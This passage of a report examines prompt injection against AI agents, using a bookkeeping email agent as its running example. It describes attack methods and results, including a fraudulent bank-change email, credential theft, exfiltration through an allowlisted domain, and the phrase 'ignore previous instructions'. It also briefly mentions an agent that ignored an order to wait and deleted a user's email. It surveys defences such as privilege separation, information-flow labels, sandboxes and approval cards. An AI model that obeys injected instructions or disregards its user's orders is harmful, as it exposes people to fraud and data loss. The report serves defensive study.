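| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

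The model with the best email result was as vulnerable in group chat as the others, because the software had presented the stranger's words as the owner's. The email figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in one of 50 cases, which would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11% even if the cases were a random sample of attacks. The figures also rely on a language model's judgment of most outcomes, although the team checked concrete effects such as sent emails and transfers.

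A later benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), found in October that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. The average includes small and old models such as Claude 3 Haiku. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The lowest attack success rates come from tests of coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex by the testing company Trajectory Labs. The company tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as the theft of sensitive data, financial fraud or the loss of a password.

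No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a separate automated check reviews each action. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable Auto-review mode, attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%). Without those checks, attacks succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models resisted nearly all attacks without the check, so it made much less difference for them than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

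Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, but Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the result.

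Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those it reported on. This makes the comparison between companies hard to interpret. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on a rival's model, or Anthropic might have trained the successors to resist the attacks that had worked before. The security company Gray Swan also trained its attacking program against Claude models, for a test of coding and personal agents in 85 situations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore advises caution in comparing different models' results on that test.

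Zero successes in 720 attempts also don't prove that the success rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.4% would still produce no successes more than 5% of the time. But ten repetitions of one scenario are not really independent. If each of the 72 scenarios counts only once, a true rate of 4% would also produce no successes more than 5% of the time. Both figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

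### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who can study the current model would not rely only on attacks tuned on its predecessor. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the effect of adapting attacks to the current model, using an email assistant with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had authorised the assistant only to read email, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent one. Fixed messages that falsely claimed permission succeeded in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had a second copy of the same model act as the attacker and rewrite the email after each failure, in three separate series of up to 15 attempts. The success rate rose to 96.7% across 150 scenarios, and the attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases.

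That attacker knew the assistant's instructions, and a judge told it which of its false claims the assistant had believed. A thief would normally have neither kind of help. However, the finished emails also worked on models they had not been written for, succeeding in 63.3% of cases with GPT-5.4, 89.3% with GPT-5.2 and 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro. These tests included no automated check on the assistant's actions. In the second round of the email contest, by contrast, no participant beat the combined defences around GPT-4o-mini, although participants could also adapt their attacks.

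Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without blocking some honest requests. Suppose an honest supplier and a thief could send accounts@ the same message, and the agent has no evidence to tell them apart. If the agent acts on the message with probability q, it carries out the thief's request with probability q and fails to carry out the honest supplier's with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so making one error less likely makes the other more likely, however good the model is.

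Whether an agent faces such a pair of messages depends on what it can verify, so the proof doesn't show that it always will. Signed mail can confirm which account sent a message, but a thief who has got into the supplier's mailbox could send signed mail too. If the firm phoned the supplier on the number already in the ledger, it would have evidence from outside the mailbox and could accept the real change and refuse the false one.

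## Limits built into the system around the agent

Calling the supplier protects the firm because the thief doesn't control the supplier's phone. Limits in the software around an agent can also work no matter how convincing an email is. For example, no message can make an agent send mail if it has no tool for sending it.

### Why an email agent is a hard case

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent fetch the data and send it out. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors usually blocked the route through which the data left.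 But people who connect tools through MCP can create the same combination themselves, and no vendor can prevent that for them.

An ordinary email agent has the whole combination by default: strangers can write to it, the mailbox holds private correspondence, and it can send mail. Willison's example of an attack is a friendly note asking "Simon's assistant" to forward his password-reset emails and then delete them.

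Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

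Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things, which matters for the accounts@ inbox. If a thief gets a new account number into the ledger, the firm could block every outgoing message and still pay the thief on the usual date. Meta's rule covers this case because the agent reads strangers' mail, has access to the ledger and can change it.

Meta uses an imaginary Email-Bot to show how a developer could remove one property at a time. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, but accounts@ has to accept mail from new customers, and a thief who broke into a supplier's mailbox would count as trusted. The bot could work without private data, but then it couldn't do the bookkeeping. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person checks the draft. For accounts@, restricting what the agent sends and changes is the most practical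 choice.

An agent may also give up one property partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent first searches the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

Meta concedes that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, where asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective. It also doesn't claim that the rule prevents an agent's own mistakes, such as deleting Summer Yue's email.

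### A reader that cannot act

A developer can split the dangerous combination between two agents. One, the reader, processes the raw email, and its only tool saves a summary. The other, the actor, can send mail or change records but receives only the summary. The summary has fixed, labelled fields, usually written in JSON, a common notation for structured data. Operating systems have long used this kind of privilege separation so that a fault in a program that handles outside data doesn't give an attacker control of the whole machine.

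Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested the idea in March with emails from the public contest on attacking an email assistant. They gave 22,899 distinct emails that had succeeded in the contest's first round to a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini, and 649 (2.83%) made it send an unauthorised email. They then tested those 649 against three defended versions of the agent. The table shows how many succeeded.

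| Task in the contest | Attacks | One agent, fixed format | Two agents, ordinary text | Two agents, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise 2 emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarise 10 emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer from emails found by a search | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a confidential figure to steal | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 92 (14.2%) | 2 (0.3%) | 0 |

Most of the protection came from splitting the agent into a reader, which writes the summary, and an actor, which can send messages. A single agent can still use the sending tool while it reads the attack, even if it writes its summary in a fixed format. The reader has no sending tool, so an attack has to make it into the summary and then get the actor to follow it.

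In the full design, Cheng and Tsao still found injected content in the summaries in 63.7% of cases. The actor didn't act on it, which they attribute to the format removing the persuasive wording around it. They also wrote a small program that looked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". During the experiment this program recorded what it found but blocked nothing, so the zero in the table doesn't depend on it.

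The comparison probably makes all three defences look more effective than they are. The researchers picked the 649 emails because each had succeeded against the single agent, but models vary from run to run, so some of the emails might have failed on a second try even with no defence. The experiment also included no attacks written for the two-agent design. An attacker who knew about the reader could write an email with the summary in mind, disguising the instruction as one of the "action items" in the summary format.

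Using several agents doesn't provide protection by itself, since one agent may trust whatever another passes on, as apparently happened in the tests by Chang and colleagues. Anthropic warns of the same danger in its own products, where a helper agent can turn untrusted text into structured facts. An attacker benefits if the main agent trusts those facts more than it would have trusted the original text. The agent that acts for accounts@ should therefore trust the reader agent's summary no more than it would trust the email's sender.

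### A false account number is still valid data

Suppose the email about the supplier's new bank goes through this design. The reader produces a record with the supplier's name, the type of request ("change of bank details"), the new account number and the date it takes effect. If the thief has also hidden a line telling the agent to forward the customer list, the record has no field for it. Even if the line ends up in a free-text field, the reader can't carry it out, and the actor may well ignore it.

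The account number goes through as intended. It has the right number of digits and belongs to a real account, so a program that checks the format will accept it. The actor receives what looks like a normal request from a known supplier and changes the ledger. No component has malfunctioned, yet next month's payment will go to the thief. Separation can stop an email from giving the agent commands, but it doesn't check whether the facts in the email are true.

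The experiment could not have revealed this weakness because the user only wanted summaries and answers, so the actor never had a legitimate reason to send anything to an address mentioned in an email. A bookkeeping agent, however, has to act on details that outsiders supply.

A stricter format would help with some requests. The reader might only be allowed to choose a category from a list and give an invoice number already in the ledger. A thief could then influence the choice but couldn't introduce new information. A genuine change of bank always involves new details, however, so a list couldn't contain them in advance. For bank-change requests, the firm could limit the actor to creating a task for the office manager to phone the supplier.

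### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control records where data came from and limits where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, a system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records how far the system can trust the data, and the confidentiality label records who may see it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the firm's policy and allows or blocks the call.

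If the model read everything directly, a label on its context would soon become useless, because one email from a stranger would make all its later output count as untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps the results of outside tools in variables. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the agent can't base a decision on a variable's contents without further secure processing. It can still pass a document on without reading it.

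At accounts@, the new account number would arrive with a low integrity label. If the firm's policy allows only trusted values in the bank-details field, the software blocks the change, even if the email has led the model to request it. This stops the false account number, which the reader alone would not do, but it also blocks every honest supplier who emails a new one. The firm would need a way to raise the label, perhaps by having the office manager phone the supplier and confirm the number on a screen that the agent can't control. If the owner finds this tiresome and decides to trust any number sent from a supplier's usual address, a thief who has taken over that address will be able to change the bank details.

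CaMeL, another 2025 design, also separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and returns values from it. The software runs the program, tracks the source of each value and can check each call against a policy before making it. Because the first model writes the program before the second reads any email, an email can supply a value but normally can't add a step.

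That protection disappears if the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL in which one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks turned off, the planning model wrote a loop that could carry out instructions for any of the agent's tools, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. Two attacks succeeded this way.

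With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in those runs but completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks. RANDORI, another system in the same paper, had near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent, so the drop in completed tasks may be partly due to CaMeL's design.

Even so, *The LLMbda Calculus* found that a small group of cases repeatedly defeated four separately built systems or fell outside their scope. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a document, but an attacker has changed the payment details. CaMeL's designers had excluded that case from the attacks they meant to stop. The paper treats such cases as a general limit of information-flow control. The user authorised a payment based on that document, and a label can record the document's source but not whether the bill is genuine.

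### Writing a rule the firm can live with

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two information-flow rules against an attack that tried to make an agent email confidential data to an outsider. One followed the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme that sorts data into levels of secrecy. The other, called toxic flow, let the agent read any file but blocked outgoing email once both untrusted input and sensitive data had reached its context. The attack failed in all five trials with either rule, but succeeded in all five when the agent had only a written instruction not to leak data. The agent completed the harmless version of the task every time.

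Five trials would be weak evidence about a model, which can behave differently on the sixth, but they are stronger evidence about a fixed rule because it gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same. We can't tell from these trials how often the rule would interfere with a firm's other work.

At accounts@, the toxic-flow rule would constantly block replies. When a supplier asks about an unpaid invoice, the agent reads the question, which is untrusted input, and looks up the invoice in the ledger, which is sensitive. The rule would then block the agent's reply. The firm could add an exception that lets suppliers learn the status of their own invoices, but it would then have to decide what happens when a supplier's accountant writes from a different address, or when a customer is also a supplier. Each exception makes the agent more useful but gives the owner another rule she might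 get wrong.

Some systems reduce this work by having a model write the policy. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes one in which a second model derives the rules from the user's request. It also describes a system that lets people program detailed permissions themselves. When a model writes the policy, fixed code will enforce any mistakes the model makes, as with the permission systems in Michael and Roesner's survey.

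### Sandboxes and outbound limits

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can use only certain files and network connections. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how well sandboxes contain agents, much of it about coding. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write only inside the user's project and blocks network access by default. Because the agent could work freely within those limits, it asked for permission 84% less often. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen.

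In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt's steps looked routine, but one told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Training the model to distrust strangers' text couldn't help, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking access to the credentials file or blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft.

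An outbound limit is usually an allowlist of destinations the agent may contact. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's servers because the product couldn't work without them. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this access to steal data. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The software let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was on the list. Anthropic now rejects any request from the virtual machine that doesn't carry the session's own token. It concluded that allowing a domain also allows everything a program can do there.

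The same reasoning applies to accounts@, whose agent has to reach its mail provider. An agent that is allowed to send mail through Gmail can write to anyone with an email address, so limiting network destinations does little unless another rule restricts the recipients. A sandbox would not protect the supplier's bank details either, because the agent changes them through an accounting connection that the firm set up on purpose. Anthropic gives a similar caveat about Cowork, whose virtual machine confines the agent to the chosen folders only until the user adds connectors.

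The sandbox itself may also have faults. Researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. In Anthropic's experience, widely used sandbox software held up, but problems appeared in the company's own additions, including the program that enforced the allowlist. Isolation can also hide an agent from a firm's security tools. Customers complained that they couldn't monitor what happened inside Cowork's virtual machine, and so far Anthropic has responded by letting administrators collect logs afterwards.

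People who run OpenClaw have to set up all these limits themselves. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 catalogued security flaws in it by May 2026, five of them critical. They tested it alongside three similar agents and found that several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. All four agents put trusted and untrusted data into the same context. The variants built with more attention to security offered fewer features.

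Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* advises running the agent on a separate, expendable machine and blocking every destination it doesn't need. The consultancy restricts OpenClaw on its own managed systems. It points out that no sandbox removes the trade-off, because an owner who chooses what the agent may reach is also choosing what she is prepared to lose.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* describes Lockdown Mode, a strict outbound limit that reached personal accounts in June 2026 as an optional setting. Hostile text can still reach the model, but fixed controls block the outgoing requests an attacker would use to steal data. Willison welcomed the setting, and added that its existence implies ChatGPT can't fully stop a determined attempt without it. Lockdown Mode also turns off live connectors and any action that changes something, which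 are the functions that make an agent useful for accounts@. OpenAI recommends it for people who handle sensitive data rather than for everyone.

### Passwords the model never sees

An agent can't leak a password or sign-in token that never enters its context. According to *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026), when Claude Duet uses a connected app, a separate service adds the sign-in token to each request after the request leaves the agent's workspace. For other websites, the user types the password into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it directly to the cloud browser. Anthropic warns that attackers could imitate the form.

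1Password, a password manager, has a similar arrangement for Claude's browser extension. Digital Trends' *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* describes how Claude asks for a saved login and the user approves the request. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the details. If the login fails, the software clears the form before Claude can read the page again.

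On 2 December, dots became able to sign in to websites through ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026). Once the user approves the login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

Hiding a password from the model protects the account against password theft, but not against someone who can steer an agent that is already signed in. If the accounts@ agent has logged in to the bank's website, a thief can email it to try to make it pay the wrong account, without the thief or the model ever learning the password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise tells companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take.

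Credential isolation is still worth having because it changes what the firm has to do after an attack. If an attacker has copied a password or token, the firm must replace it and find out where else the attacker used it. An attacker who could only steer the agent could do no more damage than the agent's access allowed while signed in.

### Reading in the background, acting later

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's help page on the limits of a dot's background research, which the company calls proactive research. The dot can read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools can't directly message other people, change content in connected apps, or control a browser or computer. Neither the user's custom rules nor the dot itself can lift these restrictions.

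This removes the third property in Meta's rule while the owner is away. At three in the morning, a dot that came across the email about the new bank could not change the ledger or reply to the thief. Scheduled tasks and work the user has assigned follow different rules, though, so a firm that tells its agent to process invoices every night has moved it out of read-only mode.

The notes are the weak point because the dot could save the false account number overnight and use it the next day, when the owner asks it to prepare the month's payments and it has the tools to do so. Meta's rule doesn't cover this, because it applies to a single session and assumes that a new one starts with a fresh context. A false note like those MemGhost plants would also be hard to find, because at launch users couldn't view or edit the dot's individual memories. Disconnecting an app doesn't delete what the dot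 has saved from it, so the remaining option was to reset the dot, which also erases its conversations and scheduled tasks.

A developer could close much of the gap by keeping the source label on each note, as FIDES does with other data. The software could then block any payment that uses a note based on an outsider's email until someone had confirmed the note.

### How much usefulness to give up

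People who work on these systems disagree about how far to rely on fixed limits. Willison distrusts products advertised as catching "95% of attacks", which he calls a failing grade in web security. If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each attack, independently of the others, someone who sends 20 different emails has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. He advises users to avoid the dangerous combination entirely.

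Models resist more than 95% of attacks in some tests. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in one benchmark, but 5–6% of the time when an attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The company therefore recommends setting fixed boundaries first and using the model's resistance as a further layer. It also argues that people give up more by not using agents as agents become able to do the work of whole teams, so, unlike Willison, it doesn't tell people to avoid the combination.

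Others object that fixed rules prevent a general assistant from doing its job. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *SIEVE* (2026) that a plan made in advance may block legitimate steps that become necessary only once the agent has read something. If an owner asks for help with "whatever came in this morning", neither the owner nor a program can list the right actions beforehand.

The SIEVE system uses fixed checks where it can and a model's judgment elsewhere. It draws up a graph of the expected tool calls and where each detail should come from. If the owner asks for a payment of $50, the amount must be 50. If an address should come from a particular field of a customer record, the software compares the two. Calls that match go ahead without further checks. When a call doesn't match, or a detail comes from free text, a model examines the call and the system approves it, blocks it or asks the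 user.

Attacks on SIEVE succeeded 0.34% of the time on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks that the FIDES team also used. SIEVE completed 87.63% of those tasks when there was no attack. On AgentLure, where the agent has to work out its actions from documents, 5.94% of attacks succeeded and SIEVE completed 97.5% of tasks. The two tests used different models, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the problem at accounts@, where an account number in the body of an email is free text that SIEVE's fixed checks can't settle. A model or the owner would then have to make the firm's most dangerous decision.

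The disagreement is smaller for an agent with a narrow job than for a general assistant. A bookkeeping agent may need freedom to interpret badly written emails, search old correspondence and draft replies, none of which moves money. It changes a supplier's bank details perhaps a few times a year. A fixed rule that blocks each of these changes until someone has phoned the supplier would require only a few calls, and the rest of the agent's work could stay as flexible as before.

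## Human approval before an action

Phoning the supplier is one kind of approval gate, a point where software holds an action until a person or a separate check allows it. Most approval gates are quicker, with a card on the owner's phone that describes the action and has a button to approve it. How well the card protects the firm depends on which actions the software holds, what the card shows, and how many other cards the owner has answered that day.

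### Choosing which actions to hold

The accounts@ agent can't ask a person to approve each of its 200 daily actions, so someone has to decide which ones need approval. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI software, lets the agent read and draft freely but requires approval for anything that writes or sends. That is a reasonable starting point, but the agent would need approval to file a newsletter as well as to make a payment of $8,400.

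A firm can decide more precisely which actions need approval by considering whether the action can be undone, who will receive the result, how much money is involved and how sensitive the information is. The agent might move an email to another folder without asking, but need approval to delete it permanently. It might remind the office manager of a deadline without asking, but need approval to write to a customer. The usual payment to a long-standing supplier needs less scrutiny than a first payment to a stranger. A reply that mentions the owner's hospital appointment needs more scrutiny than one that only says when she is free.

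The firm also has to consider what an action will lead to. If a supplier's bank details are changed, every later payment to that supplier will go to the new account, and the firm may not get its money back once the first payment is made. Yet the change looks harmless by all these tests, because it alters one field in the ledger, which anyone could change back in seconds, and it sends no message and moves no money.

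### Who sets the rules in Duet, Workspace and dots

Anthropic sets most of the rules for Claude Duet. Pogorelec lists potentially sensitive messages, payments and deletions among the actions that need the user's approval, and Punto Informatico's *Claude Duet* adds logging in and signing documents. Payments and new accounts need approval every time, so the user can't agree to them in advance. Duet can't enter someone else's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves. Background routines follow the same rules.

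In Google Workspace, a firm's administrator can set a policy that requires outside agents to get a person's confirmation before certain actions. According to Mynavi News, these include emailing people outside the firm, changing who can open a Google Drive file, and making bulk edits. Help Net Security lists sending email in general, not just to outsiders. If only external emails need confirmation, an agent could email the payroll file to the whole staff without asking, unless another rule stopped it. Google's servers and command-line tool enforce the confirmation, so it doesn't depend on the company that made the agent. Google Cloud customers can also require a person's approval, or a second proof of identity, before an agent opens sensitive storage or changes a live system.

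A dot follows OpenAI's built-in rules and any that its user adds. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which specify what a dot can do alone, what needs approval, and what it can't do at all. Users can loosen or tighten these rules, Search Engine Journal reported, but background research stays read-only. According to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026), a dot always leaves password changes to the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts.

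| | Claude Duet | Outside agents in Google Workspace | OpenAI's dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Anthropic | The firm's administrator | OpenAI and the user |
| What needs approval | Potentially sensitive messages, deletions, logins, signatures; payments and new accounts every time | Email outside the firm, changes to file sharing, bulk edits | Whatever the built-in rules and the user's rules specify |
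| What the agent can't do | Enter someone else's account, trade securities, move money between bank accounts | Anything the firm's permissions and data rules exclude | Change passwords, or do anything the user has blocked |

Outright prohibitions protect even users who would approve any action. Duet may not transfer money between accounts, so a thief who deceived both Duet and its user still couldn't get Duet to make a transfer. The same rule prevents a business owner from having Duet move money from savings to cover payroll. Anthropic also instructs Duet never to share full bank account numbers, even if the user asks, which would be inconvenient for a firm that prints its account number on every invoice.

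None of these published lists mentions a change to a supplier's bank details. Editing the ledger is not a payment, a message or a deletion, and Google's rules for Workspace don't cover the firm's accounting program. Duet might still ask for approval, because Anthropic's list gives only examples. With a dot, the owner could write a Custom Rule, as long as the accounting connector treats the change as a separate action.

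She could also tell the agent to ask her first. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests wording for such instructions, but warns that telling a dot to respect privacy doesn't restrict its access. Summer Yue's agent had a clear order to wait and didn't follow it.

### A poor card and a good one

Duet's card shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* describes a similar card that shows the merchant, items, total cost and payment card for purchases by dots. PromptQL's guide recommends adding the current state of the record, the reason for the change and a link to the source. The current state is especially useful for a change of bank details, because the owner can't judge a new account number without seeing the old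 one.

Suppose the supplier is called Northgate Paper. A poor card might read:

> Update supplier details? Northgate Paper has moved to a new bank. I'll update its record so we can pay the invoice due on the 15th on time. Approve / Reject

The agent has repeated the email's claim as a fact, and the due date gives the owner a reason to hurry. She can't see either account number, and nothing tells her that the request came by email. A better card would look like this:

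| Field | What the card shows |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Change the bank account for Northgate Paper in the ledger |
| Current account | Ends in 4471; 26 payments since 2024 |
| New account | Ends in 9032, at a different bank; no earlier payments |
| Source | Email received today at 8:12 from the supplier's usual address, with a link to the original |
| Confirmation | None yet; nobody has phoned the supplier |
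| Effect | $8,400 due on the 15th and all later payments will go to the new account, and the firm may not be able to recover them |
| Next step | Phone the supplier on the number in the ledger, unchanged since 2023, and type in the account number the supplier reads out |
| Other answers | Refuse, or send a comment to the agent |
| Expiry | Tomorrow at 5 p.m.; the current account stays in place |

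The software should fill in most fields on the approval card from the ledger and the exact tool call it will run. If the model wrote them, a thief's email could influence the wording, and the card might show a different account number from the one in the tool call.

Even the good card can't show whether the request is genuine, because a request from a thief who controls the supplier's mailbox would produce the same card. The card therefore has no ordinary Approve button and requires confirmation through a second channel. The office manager has to phone the supplier, ask for the number and type in what she hears, and the software compares it with the number in the email. If she read out the number herself and asked whether it was correct, a busy clerk might just say yes. Typing the number also prevents her from approving the change out of habit.

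A thief could get around the call by first emailing the firm a new phone number for the supplier, which looks less suspicious than a new bank account. The card therefore shows how long the number has been in the ledger, and the firm should confirm changes to phone numbers separately.

### One action or many

Asking every time, as Duet does for payments, prevents one approval from covering actions the user didn't foresee, which was Matt Robb's problem with "allow always". Tom's Guide recommends telling a dot that approval of one message doesn't extend to later ones, and that a budget limits spending but doesn't authorise a purchase.

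An owner who has to approve 60 ordinary invoices a month will soon stop reading them. OpenAI plans to let Wallet users set rules for routine purchases by spending limit, product category and time period. The owner of accounts@ could similarly let the agent pay Northgate Paper up to $9,000 a month until 31 March, but only into the account ending in 4471. Because the rule names the account, the permission would end if the supplier's bank details changed. If the rule named only the supplier, one mistaken approval of a new account could lead to months of payments that nobody reviewed.

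### Making sure that a person answers

An approval card works only if the agent can't answer it. Duet's design keeps the card outside the model, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make the agent approve its own action. PromptQL's guide recommends the same separation, and Vuppala's design also has it, since the agent can only submit a request.

Human approval is harder to guarantee when the agent can control the owner's computer, as a dot can if the owner connects it. If the approval page opens on the same computer, the agent might be able to click the button itself. ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve each purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). Tom's Guide points out that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on merchants' websites,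 and advises setting the same spending rule for every payment method.

Questions can also come from a service the agent is using. Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) explains how an MCP server can request information from the user partway through a tool call. The question goes to the agent's software, which is supposed to show it to the user and then return "accept", "decline" or "cancel". The agent's developer writes the part that shows the question, so the server cannot verify that a person saw it. A safer method for payments and authorisations is for the user to agree to open a separate web page and complete the step there.

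A fingerprint shows that a particular person was present, but not that she read the card or had the authority to approve it, so the firm must specify who can answer each kind of card. PromptQL's guide suggests sending a request to whoever is responsible for the outcome, and using several reviewers for riskier actions. At accounts@, the office manager could make the phone call and the owner could give the final approval, so that one careless or dishonest person couldn't complete the change alone.

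### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

The best evidence on how carefully people review an agent's requests comes from a controlled study Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding task in Claude Code. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

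The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the check's performance didn't change.

People usually call this decline approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving too many actions. But it explains only part of the result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer requests would probably have helped, but the testers also needed to recognise dangerous commands when they read them. Faster testers may also reach 50 requests sooner, so the decline may partly reflect differences between testers.

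Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers rejected six commands that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the software had blocked a command whenever either the tester or the check objected, it would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%) across 1,053 sessions. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person would have caught six more.

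Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. They caught 13.6% of all the commands, so they would be expected to catch about 16 of the 116 if people and the check made unrelated mistakes. The commands that got past the check were probably also harder for people to recognise, so this kind of review was a weak backup where the firm would most need one.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since the article announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, where they couldn't lose their own work. A business owner deciding about her own money might be more careful. The 89% also doesn't show how often the check would have blocked safe commands, since a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

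Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe. He points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

The percentages may not transfer well to bookkeeping. The testers could have recognised the danger from the command itself, whereas a false account number looks like any other. Someone with only the card might do even worse than the testers, but someone who phoned the supplier could do much better.

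Anthropic's data from ordinary use also suggest that people get tired of requests. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. But by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests bypassed altogether. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing them.

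### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but users can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach or wanting a smaller change. Perfectly careful users would produce the same figures if 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests deserved rejection. To find out whether people notice danger better in a plan, Anthropic would have to put a dangerous step into some plans and count how many users caught it.

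A simpler reason to show people several actions at once is that they can compare them. Suppose the owner has ten minutes to review 20 payments. On separate cards, she has 30 seconds for each. In a single list showing the supplier, amount and account for each payment, she can also notice that two are for the same invoice or that the total exceeds the bank balance. She makes one decision instead of 20 and can spend most of her time on the payments that look unusual.

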